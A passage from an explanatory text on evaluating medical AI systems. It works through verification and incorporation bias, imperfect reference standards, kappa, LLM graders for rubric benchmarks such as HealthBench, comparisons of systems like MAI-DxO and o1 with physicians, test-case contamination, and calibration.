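Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a cancer, and an AI flags 95% of them along with 5% of the 800 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy all 230 flagged patients but only one in ten of the other 770. The biopsies find 190 cancers among the flagged patients and one among the rest, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be 190/191, or 99.5%. Its specificity appears to be only 66%, because the biopsies cover all 40 false alarms but just 76 of the 760 healthy patients the AI cleared.

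If the doctors picked those 77 unflagged patients at random, researchers can correct both figures by counting each of those patients ten times. In practice, doctors pick the patients who worry them, and then the correction works only if the records show what worried them.

Incorporation bias arises when the system's output influences the reference standard itself. The system in the first section's example flagged 170 of 1,000 patients, 80 correctly and 90 wrongly. Suppose clinicians believe 30 of the false alarms and enter the disease in those patients' records. A study that relies on the records will count 130 patients as having the disease, 110 of whom the system flagged. The system's measured positive predictive value rises from 47% to 65% and its measured sensitivity from 80% to 85%, although the software is the same. The more readily clinicians accept wrong advice, the more accurate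 the system appears. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the output from everyone who helps decide the diagnosis.

### A good system and a flawed standard

Errors in the reference test distort the result even when every patient gets the test and nobody sees the AI's output. Suppose the same AI, with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, is assessed on the same 1,000 patients against a reference with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that among ill patients, and likewise among healthy ones, the AI is wrong equally often whether or not the reference is wrong.

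The reference correctly labels 170 of the 200 ill patients, and the AI flags 95% of those, or 161.5 on average. The reference also wrongly labels 40 healthy patients as ill, and the AI flags two of them. Working out the other cells in the same way gives this table:

| | Reference: ill | Reference: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 163.5 | 66.5 | 230 |
| AI does not flag | 46.5 | 723.5 | 770 |
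| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The AI's sensitivity appears to be 78% (163.5/210) and its specificity 92% (723.5/790). Of its 66.5 apparent false alarms, 28.5 are for ill patients whom the reference missed.

Researchers who know the reference's error rates can work backwards, using methods that *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares. The true prevalence is

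(share the reference calls ill + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.21 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20

so 200 patients are really ill. Let *x* be the number of ill patients the AI flags and *y* the number of healthy ones. Then *x* + *y* = 230, and because the reference calls 85% of the ill and 5% of the healthy patients ill, 0.85*x* + 0.05*y* = 163.5. The solution is *x* = 190 and *y* = 40, which gives back the true 95% for both measures.

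The correction fails if the AI and the reference make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten ill patients whom the AI misses are among the 30 whom the reference misses, and both raise the same 40 false alarms. The AI's apparent sensitivity is then 100% and its apparent specificity 97.5%, both higher than the true values. Putting these counts into the equations gives a corrected sensitivity of 124%, which is clearly an error because it is above 100%, but a smaller overlap would give a wrong figure that looked plausible.

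A worse AI can even score higher than a better one. If an AI copied the reference's errors exactly, it would miss 30 of the 200 ill patients and still get a perfect score, while the AI with independent errors would miss ten and appear to miss 46.5. Such copying is a realistic danger for AIs trained on the same kind of labels that researchers later use to test them.

### Independent readings and kappa

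A panel is more reliable if its members work separately before they discuss the case. Each expert records a diagnosis without seeing the AI's output or the others' opinions, and then a vote, a discussion or a further expert settles any disagreements. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used three senior physicians in this way to test an automated grader. The physicians had not helped to write the marking criteria and did not see each other's judgements or the grader's. Their majority view became the reference. If three experts are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. The gain shrinks if they trained together and share misconceptions.

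Researchers usually report how far the experts agreed before adjudication, but raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans. Both see a tumour in 15 scans and neither does in 70, so they agree on 85%. However, the first reported a tumour in 20 scans and the second in 25. Two people who handed out diagnoses at random at those rates would still agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of scans. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the readers achieved:

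κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one answer is very common. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of physicians to look for faults in the marking criteria of a Japanese test for medical LLMs. The physicians gave the same verdict on 93.7% of criteria, but kappa was close to zero, because two people who each object to very few criteria will agree on most of them by chance. The researchers treat the high raw agreement as a sign that the criteria were good, which may be right. But 93.6% of the criteria were approved by both physicians, so the two almost never objected to the same one. There is therefore little reason to think the review would have found any faults that remained.

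Raters can agree closely enough to have a high kappa and still be wrong. For example, two radiologists might both mistake the same harmless shadow for a tumour.

### Estimating the truth from imperfect raters

Sometimes no rater or test is good enough to serve as the standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for this situation. Latent-class models, among the most ambitious of these, treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among raters.

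Dawid and Skene published the standard version for several raters in 1979. The calculation starts from the majority opinion on each patient and measures how often each rater disagrees with it. It then re-estimates each patient's probable diagnosis, giving more weight to the raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

The result can differ from the majority's answer. Suppose half of all patients are ill. Two raters, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, say a patient is ill, and a third, with 95% for each, says the patient is healthy. The probability of these three answers is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0245 if the patient is ill and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.0855 if not. The probability that the patient is ill is therefore 22%.

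With only two raters, one group of patients is not enough to estimate how accurate each rater is. The table above contains three independent counts, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each rater. The counts are equally consistent with an imperfect reference and an AI that is 95% accurate, or with a perfect reference and an AI with 78% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

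In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that a second group with a different prevalence can resolve the ambiguity, because it adds three counts but only one unknown, its prevalence. Suppose the same AI and reference assess patients at another hospital, where half are ill. The AI's apparent sensitivity there is 90% and its apparent specificity 83%. If the reference were perfect, the AI's true sensitivity would have to rise from 78% at the first hospital to 90% at the second. An imperfect reference explains both tables without any such change, so it fits the model better.

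This argument assumes that error rates are the same in both places, which is doubtful if one hospital sees more advanced disease that is easier to detect. Both models also assume that the raters do better than chance and that their errors are independent once the true diagnosis is fixed. If several raters make the same mistake, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy and lowers that of the rater who was right. Researchers often cannot detect this from the counts alone, so they still need some patients whose diagnosis they know by other means.

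### Marking free-text advice

An LLM may recommend the right drug but give the wrong dose and leave out a warning, so a single label of right or wrong describes its advice poorly. Developers therefore use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that physicians write for each case. Another LLM, the grader, marks which criteria an answer meets.

The most widely used example is OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth up to ten points, and those describing errors or dangerous advice carry negative points. An answer's score is its total divided by the maximum number of positive points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

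To test the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. At least two physicians judged each case, and according to Borgohain and Mariathas, they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The usual measure of agreement here is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a verdict is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of times the grader used the verdict correctly, FP the number of times it used it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have used it but did not.

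As a grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 in a rerun on part of the data. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculated that physicians scored 0.672 against one another, so the grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. But because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would score 0.44, and 0.709 is only about halfway from there to perfect agreement.

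Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but were not higher when the medical question itself was unsettled. Benchmark writers could therefore remove some disagreement by saying more about the patient, though missing or ambiguous information accounted for only about 3% of the total variance.

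Scores also depend heavily on the grader, so scores from different graders are not comparable. OpenAI, grading with GPT-4.1, reported a HealthBench score of 53.0% for its model gpt-oss-120b. *MeditronFO* reported 59.9% with one grader and 69.3% with another for the same model at the same reasoning setting.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions, documentation and research. About a third of its examples come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI's product scored 59.0 and answers written by physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

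JHealthBench-L, from November 2026, adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the verdicts (κ = 0.51), with a macro-F1 of 0.756. Nine automated graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the adjudicated verdicts, and Hisada and colleagues note that all nine exceeded the agreement between physicians. However, these figures are not directly comparable, because the graders were compared with adjudicated verdicts, while each physician was compared with another physician who could also be wrong. If two physicians each match the adjudicated verdict with probability *p*, independently, they agree with each other with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement of 75.6% then implies a *p* of about 86%, so a single physician may be as good as the best grader.

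The Japanese physicians also found that some of HealthBench's criteria were wrong. One set of criteria awarded seven points for advice to stop a medication and deducted ten for the same advice. Other criteria were right only in the country they came from. In a chest pain case from Brazil, a translated criterion required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers met it, but 48 met the version adapted for Japan, which required the number 119.

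### What a rubric leaves out

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still overlook a dangerous answer, because the physicians who wrote the rubric could not foresee every mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens. For each answer from OpenAI's o3 model, they made a second version with one planted error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Clinicians reviewed a sample of these errors and judged that 80.3% of them could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

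The two versions of an answer most often got the same score. The AUROC, calculated within each pair of answers, was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to chance on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench questions had about 11 criteria each and HealthBench Professional questions about two, so fewer criteria could bear on the planted error in HealthBench Professional. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered. A high rubric score therefore shows that an answer contains what the physicians asked for, but not that it is safe to follow.

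LLM graders without a detailed checklist are poor at noticing what an answer lacks. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs to identify answers that left out something important for patient safety. Where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, the best AUROC was 0.56 (chance is 0.5). When an LLM and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time.

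DeLucia and colleagues excluded one combination in the same study that seemed to do far better, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93, because it was circular. GPT-4.1 had produced the reference verdicts by working through the physicians' checklists, and the LLMs under test worked through the same checklists.

### Graders that share the system's errors

A grader that makes the same mistake as the system will mark the wrong answer as correct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of general multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so chance would give a third. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so using a more accurate grader may not help.

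Suppose a grader is right on 90% of questions and marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own. Suppose also that when the grader and the system under test are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the system is right on 70% of questions and wrong on every question the grader gets wrong, it will appear to be right on 76%, because the grader accepts the wrong answers they share. If the system is instead right on 95%, and the grader is wrong wherever the system is, the system will appear to be right on only 93%, because the grader rejects some of the system's correct answers. Kim and colleagues found in real data that graders overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones.

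*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based grader may give high marks to GPT-generated text containing errors that neither model can recognise. HealthBench's grading model comes from the company whose models it often scores, and Microsoft's study in the next section also used a model to grade diagnoses.

Adding LLM graders helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine LLMs from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had been labelled by 100 people. The nine models were worth about two independent votes, and the best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. Clearer instructions may not help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubrics made LLM graders agree more with one another but not with people.

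Physicians therefore have to mark at least a sample of the answers. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the upper throat, the main grader matched only 51.8% of physicians' positive labels and 85.8% of their negative ones. A grader with those rates would score an answer that met 80% of its criteria at 44% and one that met 60% at 37%, reducing a 20-point difference to less than eight. The formula for true prevalence given earlier can correct for this, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate method on the same principle. But the grader's error rates must also apply to the system being tested, and they may not if that system is newer than the ones whose answers the physicians marked.

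Farrow and colleagues tried giving the grader information it did not already have. For 380 pairs of answers with equal rubric scores, a program split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each claim. It identified the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. It also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers, and the researchers could not tell how many of those claims were real errors.

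## Comparing the system with experts

Once researchers have established the correct answers, they can measure how often a system is right. An accuracy of 80% would be worryingly low for spotting broken wrists but remarkable for diagnosing diseases that had puzzled a hospital's doctors. Testing clinicians on the same cases shows how hard the task was. It also helps people who cannot check a recommendation judge whether the system is right more often than the person they would otherwise have asked.

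### A fair test for both sides

The system and the clinicians should answer the same cases, since otherwise a difference in their results may only reflect how hard their cases were. They should also have the same information if the aim is to compare how well they reason from it. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* took this approach, having physicians work through patient cases under the same conditions as an AI agent called MIRA. But restricting a doctor and a text-only LLM to a written record puts only the doctor at a disadvantage, because the doctor could otherwise examine the patient or phone a colleague. To find out whether the system is better than ordinary care, researchers have to compare its diagnoses with those clinicians made in ordinary care, with everything they had available.

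The system and the experts also need to give their answers in the same form. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared seven LLMs with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 cases. The LLMs listed between 4.4 and 5.6 possible diagnoses per case on average, and the doctors listed 1.4. A longer list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis, even if it doesn't reflect more knowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking both sides for the same number of diagnoses or by scoring only the first choice. The study also excluded eight other gastroenterologists who had answered fewer than 40% of the questions. If they stopped because they found the cases hard, the doctors' average score is too high.

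How well a system appears to perform can depend on which task researchers score, even when the cases are the same. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that LLMs in a study by Rao and colleagues were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing possible ones.

The choice of clinicians matters at least as much. A rural clinic with no specialists needs a comparison with generalists, while a hospital that might use the software instead of referring patients to a lung specialist needs a comparison with lung specialists. In *LungDiag*, a study of a system for respiratory diseases, nine certified respiratory physicians diagnosed 110 patients from their health records. The best of them had an F1 score (the measure described in the previous section) of 0.541 for the first-choice diagnosis, against 0.745 for the system.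 With the system's help, the physicians reached 0.834, so the doctors and the AI did better together than either did alone, unlike many of the pairs described earlier.

A study can also include more than one kind of clinician. MIRA's developers recruited four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital and a second group of six, ranging from a newly licensed doctor to a specialist with 15 years' experience.

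### Variation among readers and cases

*AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic for testing LLMs, included only three physicians, too few for a reliable comparison with the models. The physicians averaged 54% (±28.5 points), and the best model scored 62.1% (±3.3 points). Three different physicians might easily have beaten every model or lost to most of them.

Radiology researchers call the clinicians in such studies readers. Suppose five radiologists each read the same 100 scans and are right 75% of the time on average. If all 500 readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 points either side of that average. But some radiologists are better than others, and some scans fool nearly everyone, so the readings are not independent. The variance of the average has three parts:

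variance = V(reader)/R + V(case)/C + V(rest)/(R × C)

where R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. Suppose the radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the scans' difficulty has one of 25 points. Then V(reader) is 0.0064 and V(case) is 0.0625. The total variance of a single reading is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which leaves 0.1186 for the rest.

| Readers | Scans | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
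|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 75% ± 9 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 75% ± 7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 75% ± 6 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 75% ± 4 points |

Recruiting four times as many radiologists improves the precision of this comparison more than collecting ten times as many scans. When the AI and the radiologists read the same scans, some of the variation between scans cancels out of the difference in their performance, but the variation between radiologists remains.

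### What "as good as a doctor" requires

A study that finds no statistically significant difference between an AI and doctors has not shown that the AI is as good as the doctors, though researchers sometimes conclude this. A small enough study will rarely find a significant difference, even if the AI is much worse.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the AI. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest shortfall they would accept. They call the AI non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (the AI's accuracy minus the doctors') lies above minus the margin. Suppose an AI is right in 82% of cases and specialists in 85%, and the margin is 5 points. If one side is right and the other wrong in about 19% of cases, the result depends on the size of the study like this:

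| Cases | 95% confidence interval for the difference | AI significantly worse? | AI non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −9.0 to +3.0 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | −5.7 to −0.3 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | −4.9 to −1.1 | Yes | Yes |

The smallest study finds no significant difference, but its results are compatible with the AI being 9 points worse. In the largest study, the AI is significantly worse than the specialists but still counts as non-inferior, because the difference is within the margin the researchers had decided to tolerate.

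Whether a margin is reasonable depends on what patients would otherwise get. A margin of 5 points in sensitivity allows up to 50 extra missed cancers for every 1,000 patients who have the disease. That might be acceptable where patients wait six months for a specialist, but hardly where one is readily available. Margins can also add up. If the next system only has to be non-inferior to this one, with the same margin, it could be nearly 10 points worse than the specialists.

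Saha, Bosma and colleagues used a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 in the PI-CAI study, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2024. They compared an AI that looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans with 62 radiologists from 20 countries. On 400 examinations, the AI's AUROC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.86, so the AI was superior as well as non-inferior. The researchers also compared the AI with the reports radiologists had written in routine practice, when they had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. Over 1,000 examinations, at a threshold where the AI found the same share of cancers as those reports, both had a specificity of about 69%, so the AI no longer had an advantage. However, the reports had probably influenced which patients had a biopsy, so verification bias may account for part of the change.

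### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Much larger gaps appear in a Microsoft study of an AI system called MAI-DxO (DxO). The study first appeared as a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), and *Science* published it on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

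The researchers used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025 as diagnostic puzzles for doctors. The doctor or AI began with two or three sentences about the patient, giving details such as age, symptoms and one or two findings. They could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Most earlier tests gave the LLM the whole case at once.

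A second LLM, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and released a finding only in response to a specific request. In pilot runs, doctors and models often ordered tests that the published case did not mention, and the reply "not available" was a clue that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent results consistent with the case. Since it had access to the diagnosis, these results could have hinted at the answer. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

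A third LLM graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the diagnosis matched the published one exactly or was more specific, and a 4 meant it missed a secondary detail but the patient's care would be largely the same. Both counted as correct. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and agreed well with the LLM (a kappa of 0.70 for DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'). They differed on five, and in four they thought the LLM had been too strict.

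DxO is a procedure that can run on any capable LLM. The model plays five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best separate them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

The comparison group was 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same gatekeeper through a chat window, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

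| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement, said that DxO diagnosed up to 85% of cases correctly, more than four times the rate of "experienced physicians", and did so more cost-effectively. The configuration that reached 85% spent 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors did. The configuration that spent less than the doctors was right 80% of the time. The cost-effectiveness claim is still defensible, because the doctors spent less but usually reached the wrong diagnosis. The most accurate configuration cost about $8,400 per correct diagnosis,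 compared with about $14,900 for the doctors. These are rough estimates based on one US health system's price list and a flat $300 per visit, and they leave out the risk, discomfort and delay of testing.

Most of the gap between DxO and the doctors came from the underlying model. With a simple prompt, o3 was already right in 78.6% of cases. The panel of five improved on that by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut costs a great deal. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) makes a similar point about the version in *Science*, where the best results came from OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

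Comparing the AI systems and the doctors on the same cases would widen the gap in the table. The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent, and the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because the doctors gave 764 diagnoses and the best doctor was right 41% of the time.

The objection to the ban on looking things up was more reasonable. Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the published answers are online, but doctors in a real clinic use references. The *Science* version included doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that these doctors were right in 36% of cases, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 83% for DxO. References therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap. On a second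 set of cases, drawn from emergency admissions in the US, DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. DxO's lead was smaller on these cases, which are closer to everyday medicine than the journal's puzzles.

All of these doctors were generalists working alone. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a generalist would refer many of the journal's patients to a specialist. They argue that no single doctor could master such a range of diseases, and ask whether the fair comparison is with a whole hospital team. The published cases contain a partial answer, because the "correct" diagnosis is the one a hospital with specialists eventually reached. The study therefore supports the claim that DxO is better at these cases than a generalist working alone. That matters a good deal for remote clinics, but patients at a large hospital can also rely on other doctors, including specialists.

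None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure false positives. A system that flagged a possible rare disease in every tired patient would not be penalised for it on these cases. In general practice, where few patients have a serious disease, it would lead to many needless tests. The emergency admissions add little evidence about false positives, since hospitals seldom admit people who are well.

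The test also left out examining patients and reading scans. A doctor who asked about the abdomen received the finding in words, so the doctors and DxO both depended on whoever had recorded it. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told The Verge that DxO would still need clinical testing before anyone deployed it.

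### An LLM in the emergency department

Real patient records are a harder test than published puzzles because nobody has tidied them up. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and two attending physicians on the records of randomly selected patients at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

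*Science* published the final version on 30 April 2026. At triage, o1 gave the right or a very close diagnosis for 67% of 76 patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. In the preprint, which had 79 patients, the gap narrowed as more information came in, and by admission o1 was right in 79.7% of cases and the physicians in 75.9% and 68.4%.

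The triage percentages correspond to 51 patients for o1 and 42 for the better physician. That difference of nine is more convincing if the two rarely disagreed. If o1 alone was right for 10 patients and the physician alone for one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 80 studies. If the numbers were 17 and 8, it would occur in about one in nine. Researchers can make this calculation only because o1 and the physician assessed the same patients, and only if the split is reported as well as the averages.

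The blinding worked fairly well. The graders answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists when asked whether a human or an AI had written them. But one of them seems to have been right in most of the remaining cases, so a distinctive style may occasionally have revealed that the AI wrote a list. Two physicians at a single hospital are also a very small sample.

Brodeur and colleagues ran five other experiments. One reused the six cases from Goh and colleagues' trial, described earlier, in which doctors with ordinary reference sources had a median score of 74%. o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, had a median of 97%. After allowing for variation between cases and between participants, the researchers estimated that it scored 20.2 points higher than those doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. Six cases were too few to establish even a difference this large. The researchers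 also wrote that o1-preview performed "comparably" to GPT-4 on these cases, but they had not set a margin in advance for what would count as comparable. The interval for that difference ran from −19.0 to 27.7 points, so the results were compatible with o1-preview being 19 points worse.

The largest gap was on five cases about treatment and other next steps, where o1-preview scored 49.0 points higher than doctors with ordinary reference sources (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 66.3). The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, so different people graded the two sides. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the published paper, argues that the gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. As its title suggests, a marking scheme that gives points for each item mentioned will favour whoever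 writes the longest list, and a busy doctor rarely writes down everything they would do.

Several of the experts whom the Science Media Centre consulted praised the study but thought its results were narrower than the press coverage suggested. Aldo Faisal said that o1 worked only from text and had no access to scans, electrocardiograms or the patient. Wei Xing noted that the researchers had not analysed which patients the model failed, so its errors could be concentrated among the elderly or people who speak little English. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, whether or not they have a diagnosis. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and much better models existed by the time the final paper appeared, so the results probably understate what current LLMs can do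 on the same task.

### Test cases the model has already seen

An LLM's training data may include the cases that researchers later use to test it. The model can then recall a published diagnosis instead of working it out, and it will do worse with new patients, whose diagnoses have not been published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are an obvious risk because each is published with its diagnosis. They are behind a paywall, but developers may have obtained them, and other websites discuss them.

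One check for memorisation is to compare the model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ends. Brodeur and colleagues did this for o1-preview on 143 of the journal's cases. The model's answer included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Those percentages imply that only 34 cases were published after the cutoff. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −10 to +23 percentage points, so the check would probably have missed a moderate amount of memorisation.

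The DxO researchers set aside their 56 newest cases, most of which came out after the training data of the models they tested had ended. DxO did about as well on these as on the other 248. The developers had used those 248 older cases to refine DxO's instructions, so this result is also evidence that they did not simply fit the system to them. An LLM trained in 2026 could have seen every case in the original set, so testing it the same way would require newer cases.

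Private cases remain useful as tests for longer than public ones. Goh and colleagues' six cases come from a set that its owners have never released, so that nobody can memorise them, but a small set gives imprecise results. Hospital records like those in the Boston experiment are also unlikely to be in any training data. Gustavo Carneiro, another of the experts consulted by the Science Media Centre, thinks that only a prospective study, which tests the model on patients as they arrive, can fully rule out leaked cases. In such a study, the model answers before the final diagnosis exists.

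### When the AI is better than the experts

Researchers often measure an AI by how far it agrees with experts. As the previous section showed, this lowers a good AI's score wherever the experts are wrong, but not the score of an AI that copies their mistakes. The problem matters little while the AI is clearly worse than the experts. Once the AI is better, a disagreement is more likely to be the experts' mistake than the AI's.

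Suppose a question has two possible answers, experts are right 85% of the time, and the AI's errors are independent of theirs. An AI that is right 70% of the time disagrees with the experts on 360 of 1,000 cases and is right in 105 of them, so a clinician who always sides with the experts in these disagreements will usually be right. An AI that is right 95% of the time disagrees on 185 cases and is right in about 142 of them, so siding with the experts is a mistake about three times out of four.

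The DxO study could show that an AI outperformed doctors because its correct answers came from what the hospital eventually found out about each patient, not from the doctors it tested. Researchers can do something similar elsewhere by focusing on cases where the AI and the experts disagree, and settling them with evidence that neither had at the time. They also need to check a sample of cases where the two agree, since both may be wrong.

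Treatment advice is harder to assess in this way. Brodeur and colleagues took the marking scheme for their treatment cases from a study that drew on the consensus of 25 physician experts. If an AI scores 86% on such a scheme, the missing 14% could be mistakes or ideas better than the experts' own, and there is no way to tell which from the score. Waiting for later evidence may not help either, because a patient's recovery under the treatment they received is weak evidence of how they would have done under the one the AI would have chosen.

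## Calibration: whether the stated probabilities can be believed

Many systems attach a probability to each recommendation. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 30 in 100 patients given a "30% risk of cancer" turn out to have cancer. A specialist can compare the figure with their own impression of the patient, but a clinician who cannot check the recommendation has only the figure, and can rely on it only if it is calibrated.

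As the first section noted, the AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, into three groups and states the correct risk for each. Another version doubles every stated risk.

| Patients | Have the disease | Original system | Doubled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 (2%) | 2% | 4% |
| 300 | 30 (10%) | 10% | 20% |
| 200 | 60 (30%) | 30% | 60% |

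Both versions have an AUROC of 0.79. But if a doctor operates whenever the stated probability of disease is above 50%, the original system would lead to no operations, while the doubled version would lead to operations on 200 people, 140 of them healthy.

Something similar happened with two British models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of both on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2, so choosing the model with the higher AUROC would have meant treating nearly twice as many men.

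Calibration is the measure most often missing from studies of machine learning models in medicine, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* (Hassan, El Meligy and Talaat, 2026) found that 43 studies of AI for prostate cancer addressed it inconsistently.

### Four levels of calibration

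Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration requires only that the average stated risk equals the share of patients who have the disease. The doubled version fails because it predicts 200 cases but there are only 100. A program that gave everyone a risk of 10% would pass.

Weak calibration also requires that the risks are, on average, neither too extreme nor too cautious. To test this, researchers fit a logistic model to patients whose outcomes they know:

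logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

Here *p* is the stated risk, *Y* is 1 if the patient has the disease, and logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Ideally, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

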